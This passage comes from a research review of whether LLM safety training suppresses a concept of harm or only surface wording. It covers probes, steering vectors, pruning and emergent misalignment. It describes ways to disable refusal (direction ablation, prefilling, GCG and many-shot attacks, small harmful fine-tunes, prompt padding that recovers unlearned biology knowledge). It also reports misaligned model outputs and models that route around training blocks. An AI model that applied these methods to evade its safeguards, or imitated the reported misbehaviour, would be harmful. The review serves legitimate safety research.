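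A control task measures how much a probe can achieve this way. For example, researchers could randomly assign every possible last word to group A or group B, then train the same type of probe to predict a request's group. The groups have no meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Its selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on harmfulness} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

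If a probe scores 95% on harmfulness and 90% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorized words could explain most of its success. A control score of 55% would make that explanation much less likely.

High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds in the data. If harmful requests tend to end in different words from harmless ones, even a highly selective probe may rely on those words. To test for this, researchers need matched requests that end the same way, such as "How do I poison a dog?" and "How do I feed a dog?" They would also need to replace "poison" with less obvious wording, or the probe could succeed by spotting that word.

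### Different directions can have the same effect

Even if steering along a direction works, it may not be the direction the model normally uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show this for small interventions. Let $o$ be the model's raw output scores and $J$ the matrix that describes how they respond to small changes in the activations. Steering by $\alpha v$ then gives

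$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

If another vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ point in different directions but change the output in the same way, so we can't tell from the output which one the model uses. The proof is limited because $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. The two vectors are equivalent in general only if $v_0$ has no effect on any prompt, which is a much stricter condition.

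Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits in two models, including politeness and truthfulness but not harmfulness or refusal. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector made little difference. In one case, two steering vectors for sentiment had similar effects even though they pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54). This may mean that many vectors can produce the same effect, or that neither vector affected sentiment much.

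Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They ablated refusal directions in 12 one-billion-parameter models. Before ablation, the models failed to refuse 22% to 30% of plain harmful requests. Ablating each model's own refusal direction raised this to between 80% and 98%. In the three models where they ablated a random direction as a control, the rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, which indicates that the effect was specific to the refusal direction.

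Other directions also worked. The researchers took refusal directions from models with a different pretraining run and rotated them to fit the new model's activations. In three models, a rotated direction had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the closest of the model's own candidate directions, yet ablating it raised the non-refusal rate at least 90% as much as ablating the model's own direction. Three other rotated directions had cosines above 0.9 but produced only 59% to 79% of the effect. A direction's similarity to the model's own is therefore a poor predictor of how well it controls refusal.

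## Do harmful responses of different kinds depend on the same parameters?

In safety-trained models, harmful answers on very different subjects partly depend on the same tiny set of weights. For example, removing weights that support answers about malware also makes a model much worse at writing hate speech. This is causal evidence of a shared mechanism, which a probe's reading can't provide. But the mechanism seems to be separate from the one the model uses to recognize harm, and it's unclear whether penalty training creates it.

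### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for these weights by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. They disabled refusal in each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. Then they gave every weight $W_{ij}$ a score, averaged over those answers:

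$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)$$

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, for a score of −0.1. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −0.5, so the loss rises by about 0.1 and the harmful answer becomes less likely. A negative score therefore means the weight supports harmful answers. Weights with positive scores work against harmful answers, and the researchers left them unchanged. The score is only an estimate, because it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight goes to zero.

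Penalty training uses the same derivative for each weight, with the sign reversed, so a penalty step pushes every weight with a negative score toward zero. Pruning sets a few of those weights to zero, whereas a penalty changes nearly all the weights slightly.

Many weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary writing. To protect these, Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers from a public dataset, Alpaca. This time they ignored the sign, since any weight with a large effect on harmless answers is worth keeping. They pruned the set

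$$S = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{harmless}}(p)$$

which contains the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful answers, minus any in the top fraction $p$ for harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%. Across the three main models, the subtraction left about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

### What the pruned models could still do

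The researchers tested the pruned models on new harmful requests from HEx-PHI. A classifier scored each answer from zero to one for how willing and specific it was. In the hardest test, the researchers prefilled the opening of a harmful answer and removed the weights behind refusal. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.13 with 14 billion parameters and 0.46 with 32 billion. Llama and the larger Qwen2.5 model could therefore still produce a good deal of harmful text.

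Pruning worked better against some other attacks. Llama's score under the automated GCG attack fell from 0.281 to 0.002. Another attack put 256 invented exchanges in the prompt, in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. Pruning lowered Llama's score under this attack only from 0.425 to 0.239, but lowered the scores of both Qwen models by more than 90%.

A pruned model usually went back to refusing when the researchers prefilled a harmful opening. If they had also removed refusal, the model often wrote incoherent text. For example, one pruned Qwen model only repeated the letter "I" when asked how to poison someone's food. Pruning therefore seems to have damaged some step in producing harmful answers, without adding a safer response to replace them.

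Pruning modestly reduced the models' other abilities. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

Orgad and colleagues ran three controls:

- **Random weights.** They pruned equally many weights of similar size from the same parts of the network. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, which isn't surprising, since very few individual weights matter in a model this large.
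- **The next weights in the ranking.** Pruning these reduced harmfulness less than pruning the top group, especially under the strongest attack.
- **Factual knowledge.** They used the same method to find the weights behind correct answers to trivia questions. Pruning those weights reduced factual accuracy and harmful ability roughly in proportion.

The last control, in which the method failed to isolate factual knowledge, is the most informative. If the method could isolate any ability, its success with harmful answers would be little evidence of how models organize them. The failure suggests that harmful answers depend on unusually separable weights, though untested abilities may be just as separable.

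### From malware to hate speech

To test whether different kinds of harmful answers depend on these same weights, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights selected using only one category of harmful answers, then tested the model on another. They removed examples that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when testing transfer from malware to privacy violations.

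Pruning the weights chosen from answers in any single category substantially reduced harmful answers in nearly all the others, even with refusal removed and the opening of the answer prefilled. For example, pruning the weights chosen from malware answers also affected hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but barely with the set for trivia.

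The transfer between malware guides and hateful posts is some of the best evidence for a mechanism broader than wording. The two share few steps, so shared knowledge of criminal techniques can't easily explain it. In the ripple-effect experiment, by contrast, penalties worked best on harms with shared steps and often failed on hateful or discriminatory text.

A shared style of answering might explain some of it. The harmful answers came from the model itself, with its refusals disabled, while the harmless answers came with the dataset, so the subtraction may not have protected features of the model's own style. Since the pruned models still answered most ordinary questions well, this style would have to be one they use mainly with harmful requests. Harmless answers from the same modified model, in the same layout, would have been a better comparison.

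### What changes between SFT and DPO

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether safety training creates this separation. For each model, they tried many pruning settings and recorded how far harmfulness could fall for a given loss of trivia accuracy. Harmfulness can fall sharply with little loss of accuracy if harmful and harmless abilities are separable, but the two should decline together if they depend on the same weights.

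OLMo-3-7B's developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, which made it possible to track this as training progressed. The table shows the largest percentage reduction in harmfulness achieved while losing at most ten points of trivia accuracy.

| Checkpoint | Opening prefilled | Opening prefilled and refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1 | not tested |
| End of pretraining | 77.6 | not tested |
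| SFT | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| RL | 99.1 | 95.6 |

After SFT, harmful answers looked separable mainly because pruning raised the model's refusal rate from 46% to 96%. Once the researchers removed refusal, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 38.5%. After DPO, pruning remained effective even when refusal was removed.

This result bears most directly on the dispute over what safety training suppresses. It suggests that SFT adds a mechanism that triggers refusal, while later training changes how the model produces harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues call this change "mechanistic compression", because harmful answers come to depend on a smaller and more separable set of weights.

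However, their figures don't show that DPO made harmful answers less likely once refusal was removed. When the researchers removed refusal, prefilled the opening of the answer and did no other pruning, the harmfulness score was 0.60 for the SFT checkpoint and 0.64 for the DPO checkpoint. If safety training suppressed the concept of harm, harmful answers should stay unlikely in this test. DPO may have changed which weights those answers depend on without suppressing the answers. But the researchers had tuned the removal of refusal to make the models as harmful as possible, so it may have undone other kinds of suppression too.

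The checkpoints also don't provide a controlled comparison between SFT and DPO, because the DPO checkpoint had SFT first. Nobody gave the SFT checkpoint an equal amount of further SFT to see whether separability would have increased without DPO.

The data differ too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces most of the OLMo 3 recipe, lists 10,957 examples from one safety dataset in SFT and 2,203 in DPO. Most of the DPO data served purposes other than safety. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the DPO stage used 125,000 pairs built with a general preference heuristic, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations.

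The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), presents DPO for the reasoning version of the model mainly as a way to improve capabilities, although Orgad and colleagues describe it as training the model to prefer aligned over misaligned responses. The training pairs good answers with much worse ones, but the worse answers needn't be harmful. We therefore can't infer from the jump in the table what penalizing harmful completions does. The jump could come from DPO's comparison of two answers, the new data, or more training, and Orgad and colleagues agree that identifying the cause would take a more controlled study.

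Results from other models suggest that safety training matters. Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 90.4% with a prefilled opening, but by only 39.7% when refusal was also removed. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had safety training, the reductions were 94.9% and 97.0%. Size matters too, since harmful answers weren't separable at all in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

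### Producing harm and recognizing it

Pruned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the difference, though less well than before pruning. The researchers usually had to prefill the start of the reply to see this, because the pruned models refused even to discuss harmful requests. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, Llama refused 50% of the time before pruning and 100% after. The table shows how the models performed with prefilling.

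| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen-14B before | Qwen-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Llama's false alarms rose sharply, so its recognition of harmful requests got somewhat worse. But both models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even though both became much worse at producing harmful answers.

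"The concept of harm" could therefore refer to at least two things inside a model: the representation it uses to judge a request, which probes are meant to measure, and whatever the weights behind harmful answers have in common. When Orgad and colleagues selected weights for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm, no two of the four sets overlapped by more than about 3%.

If a penalty suppressed only the production of harmful answers, whether that counted as concept-level suppression would depend on how production is connected to the model's judgment that a request is harmful. The production weights may respond to that judgment or to something else that harmful answers share. Pruning these weights reduces harmful answers in either case.

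In Qwen, the weights for refusal and explanation hardly overlapped, but one method of pruning refusal still damaged the model's reasoning about harm. The pruned model gave fluent but absurd explanations. It said that a request about pirating software was harmful because "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to pirate-themed games.

Refusal was also much easier to locate. In each of the three models, pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as pruning them throughout the network. For harmful answers, Llama needed pruning across a range of half its layers, and even that was not enough in either Qwen model. This fits the idea that refusal is triggered at one stage of processing, while the production of harmful text is spread more widely.

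The knowledge behind harmful answers also remained. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored those answers, although some of the new ones looked like harmful instructions but contained nothing useful.

### Harmless financial advice

Pruning also changed how the models responded to harmless questions about money. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterward. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen still gave long answers to 93.3%, but it apologized in 73.0% of its replies, up from none before pruning.

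Orgad and colleagues expected pruning to affect harmless financial questions because safety training teaches models to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. If the pruned weights had represented only harmfulness, removing them should not have damaged the model's answers to these questions. The weights seem to be tied partly to subjects that the model has learned to treat with caution. These subjects are broader than particular wordings, but they match harm poorly because they include harmless requests.

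### One set of weights may not be the mechanism

Orgad and colleagues say their results show that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. When they kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model stopped working altogether. Writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, factual knowledge and other abilities that harmless answers need.

More than one set of weights may be sufficient for the same behavior. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits, small groups of neurons that can produce refusals by themselves. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a mask to sort neurons into two groups, so that the model would refuse harmful requests with only the first group active and comply with only the second.

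The method found such circuits in base models, before any safety training. Base Llama-3-8B refused 48% of a set of harmful requests. Its circuit alone, with less than 1% of the neurons, refused all of them, and the model without the circuit refused none. The researchers report this test only for harmful requests, so the circuit may refuse everything. But the result suggests that safety training can strengthen existing refusal circuits rather than create them from scratch. These circuits may come partly from refusals in the pretraining data.

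Switching the circuit off raised attack success on HarmBench from 48.4% to 91.2% for Llama, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 49.1%. The evidence for Qwen-2.5-7B is weaker. Switching the circuit off raised attack success from 32.7% to 88.7%, but switching off random neurons also raised it, to 64.2%, so general damage to the model may explain much of the effect.

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same checkpoint, they found different circuits that also produced refusals. On average, only 26% of the neurons in either of two circuits were in both. At that level of overlap, two circuits of 10,000 neurons each would share about 4,100. A circuit found this way can therefore produce refusals, but it may not be the one the model normally uses.

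Orgad and colleagues pruned refusal weights in Llama by two methods, with similar effects on behavior, but the two sets of weights overlapped by just 0.02%. The weights they found for harmful answers may likewise be one of several sets that could be pruned with similar effect. The overlap between malware and hate speech weights is still informative, because the same scoring method produced both sets, but it doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

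Safety training doesn't require one particular set of weights either, though some work better than others. Yu and colleagues trained base Llama for safety while updating only the circuit's neurons, and attack success fell from 50.3% to an average of 5.5%. When they updated the same number of random neurons instead, it fell to 20.3%.

### Emergent misalignment, the reverse case

Training a model to give one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is the reverse of the transfer seen in penalty training. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity.

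*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests also became broadly misaligned, so the effect isn't just a loss of refusal.

The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when the grader rewarded incorrect answers. Because a reward contains far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. They found an internal feature they call a "toxic persona". Steering GPT-4o toward it made the model misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better.

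Models trained on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, can learn to be bad in general, possibly because the general lesson is easier to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment is a more efficient and more stable solution than narrow misalignment. A narrow solution has to include an extra condition, such as "give bad advice, but only about medicine".

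Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a narrower solution that would fit the training data equally well but cause less misalignment elsewhere. None of the schedules achieved this to a meaningful degree. A narrow solution may still exist, because they tested only one model and dataset, and changing the schedule is a mild intervention.

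If general solutions are easier to learn, penalty training may also be more likely to suppress something general than a long list of separate phrases. That would make concept-level suppression more likely, but a surface pattern, such as an opening shared by many responses, can be general and easy to learn too.

Emergent misalignment also increases some harmful behaviors much more than others, which makes it doubtful that one concept of harm controls it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior. On their scale, zero means no change and one means the worst possible result. Llama-3.3-70B's deception rose by 0.446, but its willingness to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats rose by only 0.080.

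The average change also differed greatly between models. It was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen's unusual architecture may have limited what the fine-tuning could change. They say the reason for the broad spread is still contested.

Surface features of the training data can also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples had responses of different lengths. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

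Orgad and colleagues also tested whether emergent misalignment depends on a small set of weights. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice, used it to answer 1,000 more questions, and scored the weights on those answers. They then pruned the highest-ranked weights from the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the training subject as well as unpruned models did, but the misalignment spread much less to other subjects. In most cases, pruning weights selected using one subject, such as extreme sports, also limited the spread after training on another, such as medicine. So a narrow solution was available, and the models learned it once pruning had made the general one harder to learn.

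These weights were mostly different from the ones behind answers to harmful requests. Pruning the harmful-request weights before fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning the other set did. Fine-tuning can rebuild what pruning removes, but that probably doesn't explain the weak effect, because pruning the other set still limited the spread of misalignment after the same fine-tuning. A model therefore seems to use partly separate mechanisms to answer harmful requests and to give harmful advice in response to innocent questions, so a penalty that suppresses harmful answers to harmful requests may do little to prevent harmful advice.

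## What experiment would tell the two explanations apart?

Researchers could test whether safety training suppresses the concept of harm or surface patterns by training copies of one model in different ways, then testing them on texts in which harm and familiar wording don't always occur together. They would repeat the training with the model's harmfulness direction blocked. If the original training makes new kinds of harmful text unlikely even in new wording, and blocking the direction prevents this effect, then the training works through something like a concept of harm.

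No published study appears to do all of this. Several do one part, mostly on finished models or on emergent misalignment.

### Training the models

Comparisons of penalties with imitation usually change both what the loss does and where in the answer it acts. Six versions of the training would separate the effects of these two changes.

| Objective | At the start of the answer | Inside a harmful answer |
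|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Make a 20-token refusal more likely right after the request | Make the same refusal more likely after 20 tokens of a harmful answer |
| Penalty | Make the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer less likely | Make the next 20 tokens less likely |
| Both | Use each loss above on half the examples | Use each loss above on half the examples |

All six versions would use the same requests, the same harmless conversations and the same number of trained tokens. If imitation and penalties then work equally well when applied inside harmful answers, the usual advantage of penalties comes from where they are applied.

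Matched training of this kind is feasible. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) trained pairs of models on the same 98 harmful prompts and the same harmless examples, changing only whether the target answers complied or refused. But it didn't include penalties.

The copies should start from one checkpoint, because equally safe checkpoints can respond differently to the same training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six branches of one pretraining run. Their refusal rates were within a few points of each other after SFT, but diverged under the same DPO recipe.

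The trained models also have to be equally safe on the training requests before researchers compare them on new ones. Otherwise, one method may seem to transfer further only because it trained the model harder. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simple pattern in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one field, varying settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data. They then measured the rate of unsafe answers in that field, $p_{\text{in}}$, and in another field, $p_{\text{out}}$. For each pair of fields, the results fell close to one line:

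$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2.3% becomes −2. If harmful answers followed such a line with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that answers 10% of the training requests harmfully would answer about 22% of new requests harmfully, and a model at 2% would answer about 11% harmfully. The model at 2% would be safer on new requests only because it learned the training requests better.

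Researchers could save checkpoints throughout each run and plot them all. If penalty training and imitation follow the same line, the penalty has the same effect as imitation, only stronger. If they follow different lines, one transfers further even at the same strength.

All versions should also update the same layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope $\beta$ was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Their models learned bad behavior by imitation, though, so training with penalties may not produce a linear relationship.

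### Crossing harm with wording

The training requests might cover theft, fraud and drugs, with weapons and hate speech held out for testing. As Orgad and colleagues did in their pruning experiments, researchers should remove requests that belong to both a training and a test category. They would then write four kinds of test answer, such as these:

| | Familiar wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
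| Harmful | Numbered steps for smuggling a gun past a checkpoint, opening with "Here are the steps" | The same plan as a conversation between smugglers |
| Harmless | Numbered steps for training checkpoint staff, with the same opening and many of the same phrases | A conversation between travelers about a delayed flight |

For each answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, suppression is the average fall in log-probability after the first 20 tokens:

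$$S(y) = \frac{1}{T-20}\sum_{t>20} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the opening were included, a model that has only learned to begin with a refusal would seem to have suppressed more of the answer than it has.

The invented numbers below show suppression as a percentage of its level on the training answers. In the "either" column, harm and familiar wording each add some suppression. In the "both needed" column, the model strongly suppresses a text only if it is both harmful and worded like the training answers.

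| Test answer | Concept | Surface | Either | Both needed | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar wording | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful, new wording | 80 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless, familiar wording | 10 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless, new wording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The top row is the same in every column, and it's the case that most transfer tests have measured. Averages can mislead too. The average effect of harm is the mean of the two harmful rows minus the mean of the two harmless ones. That gives 50 points for "either" and 45 for "both needed", although the two models behave very differently on reworded harm. A better way to tell them apart is the interaction:

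$$I = S_{\text{harmful, familiar}} - S_{\text{harmful, new}} - S_{\text{harmless, familiar}} + S_{\text{harmless, new}}$$

It is 0 for "either" and 70 for "both needed". In the ripple-effect experiment, the word "Here" became extremely unlikely before a harmful answer but not before a harmless one. That result would fit "both needed" and the concept column equally well, because nobody measured harmful answers in new wording.

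*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* has the closest published version of this crossed test, but it varies requests rather than answers and uses finished models. The ripple-effect study has little on harmless answers in familiar wording, and Zhang and colleagues leave a systematic assessment of the effects on harmless knowledge to future work.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* does measure something similar for requests. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless versions in three steps, ending in this example with a question about safely obtaining documents from an office. After SFT, an uncensored Llama 3 refused 71.4% of the unreworded versions, and 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% after the first, second and third rewordings.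 Before training, it had refused less than 4% at every stage.

The experiment needs several degrees of rewording, because a single "new wording" condition would not show this gradual decline. It also needs unrelated harmless texts as a baseline. When the same researchers left harmless examples out of the training, the model refused 96.4% of even the most distant rewordings, which looks more like general caution than a reaction to particular phrases.

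Matching the wording is hard. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* pairs a request for "step-by-step instructions" on making a toxin at home with one on storing cleaning chemicals at home. The requests have the same structure, but the word "toxin" still identifies the harmful one. Each harmful text therefore needs a version without such words.

The experiment should also vary the format of the text. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of training data while keeping its content, such as by turning medical advice into code. The resulting misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

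Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can bring back suppressed material. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous biology. One unlearning method had cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 66.5% to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Putting unrelated Hindi text before the questions raised it to 57.3%. Adding such text to the harmful requests would be an easy extra test, since it leaves the harm unchanged.

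### Predicting transfer for each request

The probing test would check whether the model's representation of harm predicts which new harmful answers become unlikely. Researchers would compute a harmfulness direction from the starting checkpoint, before any of the six kinds of training.

The direction has to work on requests with new wording, and ordinary probes may not. The probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* gave harmful requests an average score of 0.97 when they were worded like its training data, but only 0.49 when they were worded differently. Training it on more varied harmful requests helped it detect more of them, but also raised its false alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound alarming from 12% to 64%.

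A possible remedy is to split a concept's direction into a part shared across settings and parts specific to each, as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) does. Here the settings could be questions, poems, code and dialogues, and only the shared part would count as harmfulness.

A direction for alarming words would serve as a control. Zhang and colleagues extracted such a direction in *Which Words a Model Fears* by comparing the effects of harm words across many prompts. Steering along it changed refusal more than steering along random directions, including ones matched for how much they altered the model's predictions.

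For each new request $i$, researchers could then fit

$$S_i = a + b\,m_i + c\,w_i + d\,s_i$$

$m_i$ is how far training moved the activations along the harmfulness direction, $w_i$ is how far it moved them along the alarming-word direction, and $s_i$ is how similar the test answer's wording is to that of the training answers. If training suppresses the concept of harm, $b$ should matter most. If it suppresses surface patterns, $c$ and $d$ should matter most.

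A small $b$ alone wouldn't refute the concept-level account, because training can change how strongly later layers respond to the harmfulness direction without moving the activations along it. The analysis should therefore also use each request's harmfulness score from before training in place of $m_i$.

Some evidence suggests that predictions like this can work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are activation directions that correspond to character traits. The activation at the last token of a prompt, measured along such a vector, predicts how strongly the model will express the trait in its answer.

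Li and colleagues predicted the effects of fine-tuning from the original model's activations. The further a prompt's activations were from those of the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. But they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts are probably less accurate. Meaning and wording also both affect the activations, so this distance doesn't separate them.

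When researchers paraphrased prompts or added random tokens, distance hardly predicted how the answers would change. A general misalignment direction gave correlations between −0.06 and 0.69. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own harmfulness scores did better, at 0.33 to 0.75. But a direction fitted to the outcome can pick up anything that predicts it, including wording. For the probing test to be fair, researchers have to choose the harmfulness direction before they look at the transfer results.

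### Blocking the harmfulness direction during training

To show that training used the harmfulness direction, researchers would have to block that direction during training and see whether transfer disappears while the model still becomes safe on the training requests. Even a strong correlation can't show that training used the direction.

The nearest precedent is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. It removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn its task without them. The directions come from either principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the main ways activations vary, or sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

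*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports CAFT's results alongside its own. The task was to teach a 32-billion-parameter coding model to write insecure code without making it misaligned in general. The original model's code was insecure in 39.9% of tests.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on new tasks |
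|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAEs | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient block, labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient block, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| Gradient block, direction found without labels, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with PCA prevented most of the misalignment, and the model still learned most of the task. The proposed experiment would similarly test whether a model can learn to respond safely to the training requests without that safety spreading to new harms.

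The gradient block of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues leaves the activations alone and removes part of each weight update. A version for the harmfulness direction $\hat{r}$ is easy to write down. If a weight matrix receives the activation $h$, its gradient at one position has the form $G = \delta h^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the error signal passed back from later layers. The blocked update uses

$$G' = G - G\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}$$

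Since $G'\hat{r} = 0$, training can't change how the matrix responds to harmfulness, as concept-level suppression would. A similar projection, $G - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}G$, stops matrices that write to the residual stream from learning to write along $\hat{r}$. Common optimizers carry over information from earlier steps, so in practice the projections block these changes only approximately.

CAFT prevents the same learning by removing $\hat{r}$ from $h$, but this also changes the model's behavior during training. Without its normal representation of harm, the model may stop refusing, and the penalty would then act on a different model from the one under study. Blocking gradients avoids this problem.

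The results could take three forms:

| Training requests | New harms | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Transfer depended on the blocked direction |
| Safe | Safe | Training used something else, or found a way around the block |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The block stopped the training from working, so the test is inconclusive |

Researchers should repeat the test with the alarming-word direction, the refusal direction and a random direction. If transfer ends when they block the refusal direction but not when they block the harmfulness direction, the refusal-switch account fits the results better than concept-level suppression does.

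### Models that get around the block

Models can learn to do without a blocked direction. In the table of CAFT results, the gradient block with a labelled direction kept misalignment at 0.6% after one pass through the data, but misalignment rose to 3.3% after two.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and reverse misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice, adding a penalty whenever training pushed one of these features further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with a moderate penalty. With a very strong one it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. Penalizing random features didn't have the same effect.

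With further training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested where it came from:

- They froze every layer after the blocked one. Misalignment still returned, so the later layers weren't needed to get around the block.
- They replaced the activations at the blocked layer with the original model's while the model wrote its answers. This eliminated the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer.
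- They searched the layer again and found other features that could control misalignment. Blocking both sets kept it lower.

The model had apparently moved the same behavior to features outside the block. In the proposed experiment, transfer that survives a block could therefore mean either that training worked through wording or that the model learned another way to represent harm. To tell which, researchers could compute a new harmfulness direction from the blocked model, add it to the block and train again from the start. They should also track transfer throughout training. If transfer is absent at first and appears later, the model has probably learned to represent harm outside the block.

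### Why one checkpoint is not enough

Two models with the same pretraining data and safety training can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues showed this with 150 models of one billion parameters each. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three models from separate pretraining runs. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared how often each pair of models failed to refuse each prompt.

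| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

So which prompts succeed depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on its data. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because GPUs don't carry out the calculations exactly the same way each time. When the researchers repeated one run from its original seed, models from the repeated run had an average correlation of only 0.844 with models from the original.

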